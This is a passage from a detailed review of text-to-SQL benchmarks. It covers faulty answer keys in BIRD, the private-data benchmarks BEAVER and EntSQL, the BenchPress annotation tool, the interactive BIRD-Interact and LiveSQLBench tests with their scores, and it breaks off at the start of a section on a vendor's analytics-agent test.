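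The repairs and extra result tables are documented, so they probably explain a large part of the puzzle. It is unknown how much is due to systems matching mistakes in the answer keys. The 96.7% score is the share of questions on which the output matched an accepted table, and the share of correct answers could be noticeably lower.

A faulty answer key can lower the scores of systems that have not adapted to it. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 294 of BIRD's 1,533 development questions on which at least nine of their ten systems failed the official test. They suspect that most of these questions have faulty gold queries. If so, even a perfect system would score little more than 80%.

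### What 92.96% means on a faulty key

The same problem affects the human score of 92.96% on BIRD's secret test set. Outsiders can't audit that set, but the same team wrote it by the same procedure as the development questions, so it may have the same share of faulty questions, 52.8%. If so, at least 46 out of every 100 of the annotators' first answers matched the key on a faulty question, since only 7% differed from the key.

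The annotators' mistakes were not independent, because they all had the same hints, including wrong ones like the K-12 rule, and the same table descriptions. Independent mistakes would hardly ever agree that often. In the database of Californian schools, one column shows whether a row describes a school or a whole district. Its description calls it "unuseful", so annotators who trusted the description left the column out and could pick a district when the question was about schools. Jin and Zhu found this problem in five questions about that database.

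The test set may be cleaner than this calculation assumes, because the annotators wrote it last, when they had the most practice. But if it contains a question like the one about K-12, an outside analyst who correctly counted the pupils in grades 1 to 12 would have been marked wrong.

A new human score on a corrected answer key would show how well people do this task. Jin and Zhu have published two corrected versions of the 498 Mini-Dev questions that could be used for this. One repairs only the gold queries, and the other also repairs the questions and hints. These appear to be the versions on which ReViSQL-K2.6 scored 93.0% and 94.2%. The people who set BIRD's human score of 92.96% might score lower on them, because they had learned the patterns in the old key. CodeS-15B had learned them too, and its score fell four points when Jin and Zhu corrected the key.

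## BEAVER and EntSQL: tests built on private company knowledge

Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 all use public databases, so language models may have been trained on them. Two newer benchmarks use data from inside organisations. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) uses private data warehouses, which are central databases that combine records from an organisation's separate systems. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from one company's financial and management reporting. *Falcon* (Luo, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is also aimed at companies. It has 600 questions in Chinese and uses an SQL dialect suited to company systems.

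BEAVER reports a best score of 11.4%, and EntSQL one of 15.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute BEAVER's low scores partly to its private data, which no public model can have trained on.

### BEAVER: questions written for logged queries

BEAVER's first version, from 2024, had 93 questions. Sixty-one were about a university's buildings, rooms and maintenance, with data spread over 99 tables in a data warehouse that *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) identifies as MIT's. The other 32 were about a computer network and its virtual machines (computers simulated in software), with 321 tables in three databases.

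The team began with SQL that people in these organisations had actually run:

1. They gathered queries from logs and reports.
2. They replaced every table name, column name and value with a placeholder and kept only queries with different patterns.
3. Two graduate students wrote a question for each remaining query.
4. Two administrators of the warehouse reviewed the questions and returned unclear ones until they approved all of them.

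The current version, which the team revised in 2026, is much larger, with 9,128 questions on 812 tables in 19 fields, according to the project website. Chen and colleagues expanded it by generating queries from templates based on the logged ones, and experts checked the results. The *Dataset Card for beaver-query* divides the generated queries into three groups: structurally complicated ones that need no inside knowledge, simple ones that need it, and complicated ones that need it.

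A question from the first version shows what such knowledge can look like. A member of the facilities staff wants the rooms and floor area of two engineering departments, building by building, with street addresses. The correct query needs these conditions:

```sql
WHERE department_name IN ('Electrical Eng & Computer Sci',
                          'Materials Science and Eng')
  AND address_purpose = 'Street'
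```

GPT-4o wrote out the departments' names in full, but the warehouse stores only the abbreviated forms, so the query would find nothing. The model also left out the second condition. In the paper's sample rows, one building has a street address at 68R Heroic Drive and a separate mail address at 32 Hope Drive. Even with the right department names, GPT-4o's query would list that building twice, once under the mail address, where nobody works. GPT-4o was given only the names and types of the columns and could not look at the rows.

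### Scores with and without help

For the current version, Chen and colleagues ran seven models in each of four setups. A full schema would not fit in the prompt, so a search program first picked the tables whose descriptions were closest to the question.

The best result was 11.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReFoRCE, the scaffold that explores columns and votes. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.2 reached 10.8% and the weakest model, MiniMax M2.1, reached 7.7%, so the choice of model made little difference. DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL did worse than a plain prompt with a few worked examples. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their built-in examples, which suit Spider and BIRD.

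Chen and colleagues contrast their 11.4% with ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0. The two scores aren't directly comparable. The higher one matches the leaderboard entry that used OpenAI's o3 on Spider 2.0-snow, whose questions had long been public.

An oracle setting gives a more informative comparison. For every question, annotators had recorded the right tables, the columns that link them, the columns that match each phrase, the conditions that depend on inside knowledge, and a breakdown into smaller steps. The table shows execution accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven models.

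| Set-up | No help | Right tables, links and columns | All five kinds of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE | 9.5 | 18.9 | 25.9 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 7.6 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| DIN-SQL | 5.1 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| DAIL-SQL | 3.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |

Help with schema linking doubled ReFoRCE's score, and the other two kinds of help added seven points. With all three, GPT-5.2's score rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. It still got about seven in ten questions wrong, even though it had been told which tables and columns to use and which special conditions to apply.

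Chen and colleagues examined 275 of the queries that were wrong despite the help. In 46.8%, the analysis was structured wrongly, typically because the model grouped rows at the wrong level or applied a filter before adding up values instead of after. Another 35.2% used the wrong tables, columns or links, and 18.0% had wrong or missing conditions. In one silent error, the SQL for a question about academic buildings that the university owns left out both conditions and covered all buildings.

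The second group is odd because the prompt named the right tables and columns, so the models must have ignored some of that help. Some queries marked as errors may also be valid alternatives. Wenz and colleagues note that several different queries can often answer the same question in MIT's warehouse, since the same information sits in more than one table. Jin and Zhu's audit did not cover BEAVER, so its share of faulty gold queries is unknown, and 30.1% may understate what the models can do.

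The scores are also getting old. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still gives GPT-5.2's 10.8% as the state of the art on the current release. Other papers have used parts of BEAVER, but they don't settle how newer models would do. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports gains on 300 questions, but the gains were too small to be conclusive. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests an Amazon system that learns a database's structure from past queries. The system wrote SQL that ran for 200 of 209 questions, compared with 127 for a simpler method. But a language model judging the answers preferred the new system's in only 95 cases and the simpler method's in 71, and the paper gives no execution accuracy for this test.

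### The same models on four benchmarks

Wenz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on BEAVER, illustrate the drop from public to private data with a chart of scores on Spider, BIRD, BEAVER and FIBEN, a public benchmark of 300 finance questions. Each bar shows the best system on that benchmark, and the four systems are all different, although their text describes the chart as a comparison of the same models. The chart therefore can't show how any one system's score changes on private data.

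The first version of the BEAVER paper compares the same models on different benchmarks. Chen and colleagues pooled all the tables of each benchmark and gave the model one worked example and the ten tables that looked most relevant. In a second run, they gave it exactly the tables that the gold query uses. The figures below are the 2024 execution accuracies, in per cent, with two measures of difficulty derived from Wenz and colleagues' data. For BEAVER, the difficulty measures cover only the MIT warehouse.

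| | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN | BEAVER (93 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten likely tables | 60.4 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, right tables | 68.0 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, ten likely tables | 59.2 | 24.5 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, right tables | 68.3 | 30.4 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| Tables per gold query | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Calculations over groups of rows, per gold query | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

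The two models had already lost most of their accuracy on public benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell by 50 points between Spider and FIBEN, both public, so it could lose only ten more on BEAVER. The scores fall as the queries use more tables, though four benchmarks are too few to prove that the extra tables cause the drop.

### BenchPress: turning a company's own logs into a test

BEAVER's scores come from a few organisations, and another company would want to know how a system does on its own tables. Most companies have logs full of SQL but no questions to go with them, and the people who could write the questions are busy administrators. BenchPress is free software that speeds up this step:

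1. The company uploads its schema and its SQL logs.
2. The program splits a nested query into simpler parts.
3. For each part, it looks up the relevant tables and similar queries that someone has already described.
4. A language model drafts four descriptions in ordinary language.
5. If the program had split the query, it merges the descriptions of the parts into one.
6. A person picks, edits or rejects the drafts and can add what the model did not know, for instance that "J-term" at MIT means a one-month term in January. The program uses these notes for later queries.
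7. The company exports the finished pairs of question and query and can then run any text-to-SQL system on the questions.

Splitting the queries seems to help a great deal. In *BENCHPRESS*, a set of conference slides, Wenz, Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on BEAVER queries was 28.9% when the model had only the SQL and its output, 41.7% when it also had the schema and examples, and 68.0% when the program also split the queries.

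Wenz and colleagues tested BenchPress with 18 people, each of whom described 30 queries from BEAVER and BIRD. One group used BenchPress, one an ordinary chatbot, and one neither. On the BEAVER queries, the descriptions were 86.1% accurate with BenchPress, 66.2% with the chatbot and 60.1% by hand. The average time was 16.1 minutes with BenchPress, 16.2 with the chatbot and 102.1 by hand. With only about six people per group, the exact figures are imprecise, but the time saved by using either tool is large enough to take seriously.

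Even with the tool, about one in seven descriptions of the BEAVER queries was incomplete or wrong, and such errors would end up in the company's answer key. A logged query can also contain a mistake. An administrator should therefore check the SQL as well as the question, as Jin and Zhu's findings on BIRD suggest.

A faithful description of a query may also be easier to answer than the question someone originally asked. For the shop's gold query, a good description would be "How many different customers placed an order from July to September 2026?" This omits the word "active", so a model no longer needs to know what the shop means by it. A test full of such questions would usefully measure SQL skill on the company's tables, but not knowledge of the company's definitions. The annotator would have to restore the staff's own wording to test that.

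### EntSQL: the rule is on one of ten pages

Liao and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, designed EntSQL around those definitions. They started from logs of questions employees had asked in five areas. Treasury (441 questions) and finance (351) make up three-quarters of the benchmark. The rest covers human resources, business management, and the company's union and party work.

For each question, experts wrote the gold query and a few short statements of the business rules behind it, which Liao and colleagues call evidence, as in BIRD. They then worked the evidence and other business material into longer documents, which average 3,600 to 5,300 tokens per area, or roughly ten pages. The team replaced names, dates and amounts with invented ones, consistently across tables so that the links between them still work. Finally, they translated everything from Chinese into English and had specialists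 check it.

The benchmark has 1,066 questions, each in both languages, which cover 35 tables with 1,489 columns in total. By the team's count, 96% of the questions need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema.

Liao and colleagues give one question as typical. The user wants to "Compare FY2024 and FY2025 revenue growth for top 10 products" and to see how each cost item changed. A system has to settle several things before it can write any SQL:

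- It needs the dates of the company's financial year, which may not start in January.
- It has to know which products count as one product, because departments may group them differently.
- It has to choose the measure and the year for the top 10.
- It needs the company's definition of revenue, including any adjustments that managers make in their reports.
- It has to decide what "growth" refers to. The growth from 2024 to 2025 is one number per product, but the growth in each of the two years also requires data from 2023.

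The schema may have a column for each candidate, so a wrong choice would produce a tidy table with wrong figures.

The team tested every system in three ways: with only the question and schema, with the document added, and with the short evidence in place of the document. The scores below, from June 2026, are execution accuracy in per cent on the English questions. Claude Code, an agent that can run queries and revise them, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. The other systems in the first six rows had to answer in one turn.

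| | Question and schema | With document | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5.5 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| Claude Code, sample of 212 questions | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| Human experts, same sample | 33.5 | 46.2 | 84.0 |

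The document roughly doubled most scores. The evidence raised them by another two to six points, which is how much the systems lost by having to find the rule themselves. Liao and colleagues conclude that picking the right rule out of a long text is a key bottleneck. That seems to fit the experts better than the models. The experts gained 38 points when they got the evidence instead of the document, so finding the rule was most of the problem for them. Claude Code gained about six points on the same questions and still failed four out of five when given the rule.

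Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong answers by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. In 54.6%, a filter was wrong: the model left out a condition, added an unnecessary one, put it on the wrong column or used a value that the column does not contain. Another 14.4% covered the wrong reporting period, department or other range of data, and 10.0% grouped or combined the numbers wrongly. For example, if a document says on its eighth page that revenue excludes sales between subsidiaries, a model that misses the line or filters the wrong column returns a total that is too high but looks plausible. Lei and colleagues' agent had similar trouble turning Spider 2.0's documents into SQL.

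Accuracy was lower on longer queries. When given evidence, Claude Code solved 33.8% of the questions whose gold query has fewer than 200 tokens and 10.4% of those with more than 400.

The eight systems' average score on the 351 finance questions was strangely low, at 0.0% with the document and 0.1% with the evidence. These questions are hard, but about half have gold queries of short or medium length, and the same systems averaged 19.0% on business management, where most queries are of medium length. People can evidently answer finance questions. If the experts' sample of 212 questions included finance in proportion, about 70 were on finance, and the experts made only 34 mistakes in total, so they got at least half of the finance questions right. I suspect that finance has some convention about the expected output, such as units or the choice of columns, that the experts knew but that was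 missing from the evidence. If so, the overall scores understate the systems' ability. Without finance, Claude Code's score with evidence would be about 32%.

Translation probably doesn't explain the low scores. In business management, the averages in Chinese and English differed by less than a point. The same comparison for finance is uninformative because scores were near zero in both languages. EntSQL comes from a single company, as Liao and colleagues point out, and another firm's rules may be easier or harder to apply.

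### Does it matter that the models have never seen the data?

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues gave three reasons for the low scores: models cannot train on private warehouses, the schemas are more complex, and so are the questions. In *Mind the Data Gap*, Kayali, Wenz and colleagues make the first argument about other tasks that use company data, which they call "dark data". If lack of exposure is the main problem, models should do badly on any company's data, even when the questions are easy. If it is difficulty, models should already answer easy questions well, and better models should gradually manage the hard ones.

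Models remember public benchmarks. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (2024) found effects of exposure to benchmark data in GPT-3.5 and signs of them in GPT-4. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to answer public benchmark questions without showing it the schema. It reproduced between 48% and 92% of the gold queries word for word, depending on the benchmark.

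But a model can remember the answers without relying on them. Memon and colleagues also changed every table and column name in the test databases, and the model's accuracy held up when it could run queries. They also tested it on 227 new questions about databases published after its training had ended. It answered 95.6% to 97.4% correctly, compared with 77.26% on 796 questions from BIRD's training databases. The new questions were probably clearer, and BIRD's faulty gold queries must have lowered its score there. Still, a model that depended on having seen the data could not have answered the new questions so well.

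Databases made for publication usually have readable names, however. BEAVER has tables called `FCLT_ROOMS` and `SIS_SUBJECT_CODE`, so the result may not carry over to it in full. BEAVER's own groups of questions help here, because they separate inside knowledge from complexity. These are ReFoRCE's average scores over the seven models, in per cent:

| | Needs inside knowledge | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
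| Simple query | 32.0 | no such group |
| Complicated query | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Needing inside knowledge lowered scores by less than two points among complicated queries, while complexity lowered them by 27 points among queries that need inside knowledge. The table has no group of simple queries that don't need inside knowledge, so it can't show how much that need lowers scores on simple ones. The 32.0% score on simple queries that do need it is low enough to suggest a large effect. All the groups also use unfamiliar schemas, so the table can't isolate the effect of the schema.

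The other evidence suggests that the low scores are mostly due to difficulty. FIBEN and Spider 2.0 are public, and 2024 models did badly on both. BEAVER's oracle setting gives a model much of what it would have learned from seeing the warehouse, including the tables, the links and the special conditions. GPT-5.2 still scores 30.1% in that setting. On EntSQL, experts scored 64 points higher than Claude Code, with both given the same evidence.

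Models also make some errors because they can't query the database, rather than because they haven't been exposed to private data. In the first BEAVER test, GPT-4o filtered for the term `2024F` when the warehouse has `2024FA`. It counted only classes marked "Virtual" as virtual, although the column also contains "online", "webinar" and "remote". An agent can find such values with one query.

A company's definition of revenue may not be in the database at all. In that case, a model can't learn it from public text or find it by running queries, so somebody has to write it down. On EntSQL, giving Claude Code a document with such definitions raised its score by nine points. I think long, complicated queries account for most of the gap on both benchmarks, unwritten or hard-to-find rules for a smaller part, and the models' lack of training on the data for little of it.

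BEAVER may soon allow a more direct test of how much exposure to a benchmark's questions raises a model's score. Chen and colleagues have published 7,978 of its questions with their SQL and kept the remaining 1,150 secret. Future models will probably train on the public questions. If the two sets are equally hard, the difference between a model's scores on them will measure the effect of that exposure.

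## BIRD-Interact and LiveSQLBench: unclear questions, follow-ups and changing rules

In the benchmarks described so far, the user asks one finished question and never speaks again. People at work rarely behave like that. The shop owner who asks about active customers may hear "2" and reply, "No, I meant the ones who logged in." The next message may be "And the quarter before?" or "Mark those customers as active in the system." That last request changes the database:

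```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN active boolean DEFAULT false;

UPDATE customers SET active = true
WHERE customer_id IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM orders
  WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01');
```

If the system has misunderstood "active", the mistake now sits in the shop's records, and later queries will rely on it.

The team behind BIRD built a benchmark for such conversations with Google Cloud. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025) describes a full version with 600 tasks on 22 databases and a Lite version with 300 tasks on 18 simpler ones. About a third of the tasks change the database. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

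### Making clear questions unclear

Huo and colleagues started from clear questions in LiveSQLBench, another benchmark by the same team. Each of its databases comes with a knowledge base, a collection of definitions that build on one another. Twelve annotators then removed information in two places:

- **The question.** "People over 80" becomes "elderly people". The annotators also dropped details such as how many decimals to show or how to rank ties.
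- **The knowledge base.** They deleted single definitions, or one from the middle of a chain, so that a system finds the start and the end of a calculation but not the step between them.

The databases also have problems, such as empty cells and numbers stored with their units. On average, a task has 3.9 planted gaps in the full version and 5.2 in Lite. For every gap, the annotators recorded the piece of the gold query that fills it, such as `WHERE age > 80`. They had to check that nobody could solve the task without the missing facts, and that an expert who had them could reconstruct the exact query.

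Each task also has a follow-up, which the system receives only after solving the first question. Some follow-ups change a filter ("Only engineers") or the subject ("What about Product B?"). Others depend on changes the first query made to the database. For example, if that query created a table of employees who earn more than 100,000, the follow-up may ask for the engineers in the new table.

### A language model plays the user

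A language model plays the user, because a fixed script can't answer questions that nobody foresaw and hiring people to answer them in thousands of runs would cost too much. If it improvises, the model tends to give away the solution, because it is given the gold query. Huo and colleagues therefore split the job into two steps.

In the first step, the model sorts the system's question into one of three types. If the question is about a planted gap, the answer comes from the recorded piece of the gold query. If it is a reasonable question about something else, such as the sort order, the model finds the part of the gold query that answers it. If the system is trying to get the solution, the user refuses. In the second step, the model writes the reply in ordinary language. This costs about three cents per task.

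### The objects that need urgent care

In one task about a collection of ancient objects, the user wants a database function that ranks those in need of "urgent care". The ranking should follow a score called AVS, which is calculated from two other scores, IF and CPI. The annotators removed AVS from the question and its definition from the knowledge base, but left the definitions of IF and CPI.

In the agentic mode, every action costs points, and the system knows how many it has left. The budget is

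$$B = 6 + 2m + 2p$$

where m is the number of planted gaps and p is the user's patience, normally 3. With two gaps, the system has 16 points. A good run could go like this:

| Action | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the schema | tables and columns | 1 |
| Ask the user what "urgent care" means | "Rank them by AVS" | 2 |
| Read all definitions in the knowledge base | IF and CPI, but no AVS | 1 |
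| Ask the user how to calculate AVS | the formula | 2 |
| Run a trial query | a plausible ranking | 1 |
| Submit the function | accepted | 3 |

This leaves six points for the follow-up. A system that guessed what "urgent care" means would have used three points on a wrong submission and received little information about why it was wrong.

To score the submission, a script calls the new function and checks that it returns the Ancient Scroll with 7.20, the Bronze Vase with 6.85 and the Stone Tablet with 6.50, in that order. For tasks that only read data, the script removes rounding and `DISTINCT`, then compares results much as BIRD does.

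The conversational mode follows a fixed order. The system starts with the schema and the knowledge base in its prompt. It may ask one question per turn, for up to three more turns than there are gaps. It then submits a query and, if that fails, one correction.

Huo and colleagues report the success rate on each part of a task. They also calculate a reward that gives 70% of the credit for the first question and 30% for the follow-up. In the conversational mode, they deduct credit for corrected answers.

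### Completion rates in 2025

The table gives each model's success rates on the full version, in per cent, from one run. "Both" is the share of tasks in which the model solved the first question and the follow-up.

| Model | Conversational: first | Conversational: both | Agentic: first | Agentic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
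| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| o3-mini | 24.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |

GPT-5 ranked last in the conversational mode and first in the agentic mode on users' initial questions. To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave it the finished clarification dialogues of Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini and had it write only the SQL. Its success rate rose considerably, so its clarifying questions had limited its conversational score more than its SQL had.

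Tasks that change the database were easier. As an agent, GPT-5 solved the first question in 58.4% of them, compared with 15.6% of the tasks that only read data. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the standard patterns that such operations follow, while analytical questions depend on each company's own logic. The scoring may also contribute, because a script that checks a few properties of the changed database can be more lenient than a comparison of whole results.

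Huo and colleagues also conclude that follow-ups are harder than first questions. The "both" columns can't show this, because a system that fails the first question never gets the follow-up. GPT-5 as an agent solved 175 first questions and then 102 of their follow-ups, or 58%, twice its rate on first questions. Those 175 were probably the easier tasks, so the 58% doesn't prove that follow-ups are easy either.

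### What more questions buy

On average, a task has about four gaps, but the models asked only roughly one question. Huo and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and attributed more than 80% of them to gaps the system had not cleared up.

They then varied the user's patience on the Lite version from 0 to 7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved steadily with more turns, until it did as well as when it received a complete, clear question at the start. According to *BIRD-INTERACT 1.0*, the guide to the benchmark's code, it was the only model to do so.

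A much newer model still asks too few clarifying questions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 171 first questions from Lite that it could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. It solved 22.8% of them when it couldn't ask anything, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question the simulated user. Even then, it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 gaps per task, so some of its correct answers rested on a guess that happened to match what the user wanted.

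When told to ask two questions, the model solved 64.9% of tasks, and when told to ask ten, it solved 88.9%. Few managers would answer ten questions to get one number, and about half of the ten were wasted. On average, 2.9 questions per task concerned details that made no difference, and the user couldn't answer another 1.8.

Asking the model to plan its questions didn't solve the problem. It planned 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3, because after a few answers it was confident enough to write the query and dropped the rest. Li and colleagues then had a program keep the list of planned questions and block the final query until the model had asked or deliberately deleted each one. The model then asked about 87.5% of the gaps, up from 80.8%, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer with a gap still open fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. The gain is modest, but a company could add the same check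 to its own system without changing the model.

The study kept only tasks whose first question Opus 4.8 could solve when given every clarification in advance. That left 171 of 300 Lite tasks (57%) and 225 of 600 full tasks (37.5%), so most of a 2026 model's failures on the full version would remain even if it asked perfect questions. This is consistent with the finding that missing clarification caused over 80% of the earlier failures. A system that never asks what "urgent care" means fails for that reason, but it might have written a wrong query even if it had asked.

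If Opus 4.8 solved 74.3% of the 171 tasks by asking, it solved about 127, or 42% of the 300 Lite tasks. The best 2025 score on Lite's first questions was 37.3%, by o3-mini in the conversational mode. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues left out gaps such as missing rounding instructions, and Opus 4.8 might have solved some of the tasks they removed.

Faulty gold queries may account for part of the rest. Huo and colleagues invited ten database experts to review 300 examples, and the experts accepted 98.7% of the gold queries. That is reassuring, but BIRD's annotators had also agreed on their gold queries before Jin and Zhu found faults in half of the questions they audited. Their audit did not cover BIRD-Interact.

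### How much the simulated user resembles a real one

Huo and colleagues checked the simulated user in two ways. In the first, annotators wrote 2,100 questions that a system might ask, including improper ones such as a request for the gold query, and another language model judged the replies. One-step simulators handled the improper questions badly. One based on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 67.4% of them, while its two-step version failed on 4.6%. The difference was small on legitimate questions, where about 90% of the one-step simulators' replies were acceptable, compared with 94% to 95% for the two-step ones.

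In the second check, database experts played the user for all seven models on 100 tasks, and the team compared the success rates the models achieved with the experts to those they achieved with the simulator. The correlation was 0.84 for the two-step simulator based on GPT-4o and 0.61 for the simple one. With only seven models, the true value behind the 0.84 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1, so the data don't reliably show that the two-step version is closer to people. They do suggest that models that do well with the simulator also do well with experts.

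Neither check involved ordinary business users, and the simulated user differs from them in ways that make the test easier. It always knows what it wants, down to the exact formula. The shop owner, if asked what "active" means, might say "customers who are still with us", or give one definition on Monday and another on Friday. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have only a vague goal, and say they gave the simulator the gold query to make the evaluation reliable.

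A test script also checks each submitted query, so the simulated user can tell the agent whether it is right. An agent with enough points left can try again after a failure. A real user who gets 4 instead of 2 usually can't tell that the answer is wrong, so the benchmark is least realistic about silent errors, the failures that matter most to a company.

In other ways the test may be too hard. Every task has several gaps, and the annotators made sure that each one would block a correct answer. Exploring the database also uses up a system's limited budget. Real questions may have fewer gaps, and a company can let a system check the schema more than once. Huo and colleagues plan to test models without the budget in a future version.

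### LiveSQLBench: clear questions on new databases

LiveSQLBench, the source of BIRD-Interact's tasks, keeps the questions clear and gives the system the full knowledge base. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025), the project's website, presents the benchmark as staying ahead of models' training data. The team keeps adding databases and tasks, and with each release it holds back one set of tasks, which it publishes with the next. The gold queries are not on the public download page, but anyone who sends an email with the right subject line receives them automatically. This keeps them away from programs that collect training data from the web, but developers can still get them by email.

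The table lists the three releases so far. The sizes come from the project's code repository, bird-bench's *LiveSQLBench* (2025).

| Version | Released | Databases | Tables per database | Columns per database | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Lite | May 2025 | 18 | 10 | 127 | 270 |
| Base-Full v1 | September 2025 | 22 | 11 | 91 | 600 |
| Large v1 | March 2026 | 18 | 54 | 986 | 480 |

Prompts for Large average about 84,000 tokens, which today's leading models can read at once, unlike the largest schemas in Spider 2.0. The tables have only about 2,000 rows each, so Large tests how well a system finds the relevant columns among a thousand, but it is a poor test of whether queries are slow or expensive.

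The website's ranking of 2 March 2026 combines the two base versions, which have 870 tasks in total. The table shows the percentage success rates of six models, first with a single answer and then in OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that explores the database from the command line.

| Model | Single answer | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.5 | 39.0 |
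| Kimi 2.5 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 24.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | 25.5 | 24.0 |

Exploration added six to nine points for three of the models and almost nothing for the others. It helped less than on Spider 2.0-Snow, where GPT-4o's score rose from 2% to 13%, probably because a model that answers LiveSQLBench in one go already has the whole schema and all the definitions. Exploration can also be expensive. An early agent that loaded the full schema and every definition cost $0.89 per task with Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with $0.06 for a single answer.

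Newer scores are scarce. The *LiveSQLBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists MiniMax M3, a 2026 model, at 40.2% on Base-Full. Opus 4.8, also from 2026, had a similar score on BIRD-Interact's full version, where it solved 37.5% of first questions when given all the clarifications. Those questions are based on the same 600 tasks as Base-Full.

### What a bigger schema does

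Both o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about half their accuracy between Base-Lite and Base-Full, although Base-Full's databases have fewer columns. On Base-Lite, o3-mini solved 129 of 270 tasks (47.8%). Its combined score on the two versions was 31.15%, or 271 of 870 tasks, which implies that it solved 142 of the 600 tasks in Base-Full (23.7%). By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.6% to 20.0%.

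The wording of the questions is one likely cause. The repository gives the same request in both styles. In the formal style of Base-Lite, the user asks for "a comprehensive DPQ index for each archaeological location", and DPQ is the name of an entry in the knowledge base. In the colloquial style of Base-Full, the user wants "a metric quantifying its digital preservation quality", and the system has to work out that this means DPQ. Base-Full also has messier data, with empty cells, duplicates and inconsistent formats, so the scores don't show how much effect the wording has on its own.

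The March 2026 ranking doesn't include Large, so it can't show how the same models perform with ten times as many columns. Scores on Large wouldn't isolate the effect of the extra columns either, because that release has its own set of 480 tasks and changes some of the business rules. Liu and colleagues' test on Spider 2.0-Snow gives a better indication. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell by more than half between small and medium databases, but the questions differed too. A controlled experiment would ask the same questions of the same database twice, once with only the original columns and once with a thousand more.

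### When the rules change

With Large, the BIRD Team introduced what it calls business rule drift: definitions in the knowledge base can change from one release to the next, so a model has to apply the current text rather than a rule it may remember from training. Suppose the shop decides that from 2027 a customer counts as active only after two orders in a quarter. Applied to the third quarter of 2026, the old rule gives 2 active customers and the new one gives 1, because Ben ordered only once. A model that had learned the old rule, or copied it from an earlier query, would return 2, and the query would run without an error message.

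This tests whether a model follows the definition it receives. In a company, knowing which definition is current is often harder. The old one may still appear in a slide deck, a saved report and hundreds of logged queries, while the new one is in a recent email. A question asked in 2027 about 2026 might need either definition.

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sports question-answering product at Alibaba. Over six months, the company added three data sources and modified more than 100 fields. While the team maintained the system by hand, its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks. This was partly because the data changed and partly because users asked different questions once the season ended. Database questions fell from 63% of the total during the playoffs to 43% in the offseason.

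## One agent, 107 company questions and different kinds of context

On EntSQL, a document with the company's own rules raised the best agent's score by nine points, but the agent still failed about five questions in six. A company could write better documents or look for the rules in queries its analysts have already run. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) compared these options. Sikaria's team ran one agent on 107 questions about its own business more than 150 times, changing the context between runs. The agent answered 32% of the questions correctly with only the table definitions and 83% with metric definitions mined from past queries.

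Atlan, the company behind the test, sells software that organises what a company knows about its data, which is the kind of context that won. Sikaria, whose team also built the set-ups that lost, has long written for Atlan's blog as a member of its staff. Atlan's *What Is SQL Intelligence?* describes a feature that reads a table's query history to work out which business questions people ask of it. According to AI Engineer's *WTF Is the Context Layer?* (2026), another Atlan product turns dashboards and old SQL into tests for agents. The newsletter that published the test used to be called Metadata Weekly, and Reletter's *Metadata Weekly*, a directory page, lists an Atlan founder as its author.

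### How the test worked

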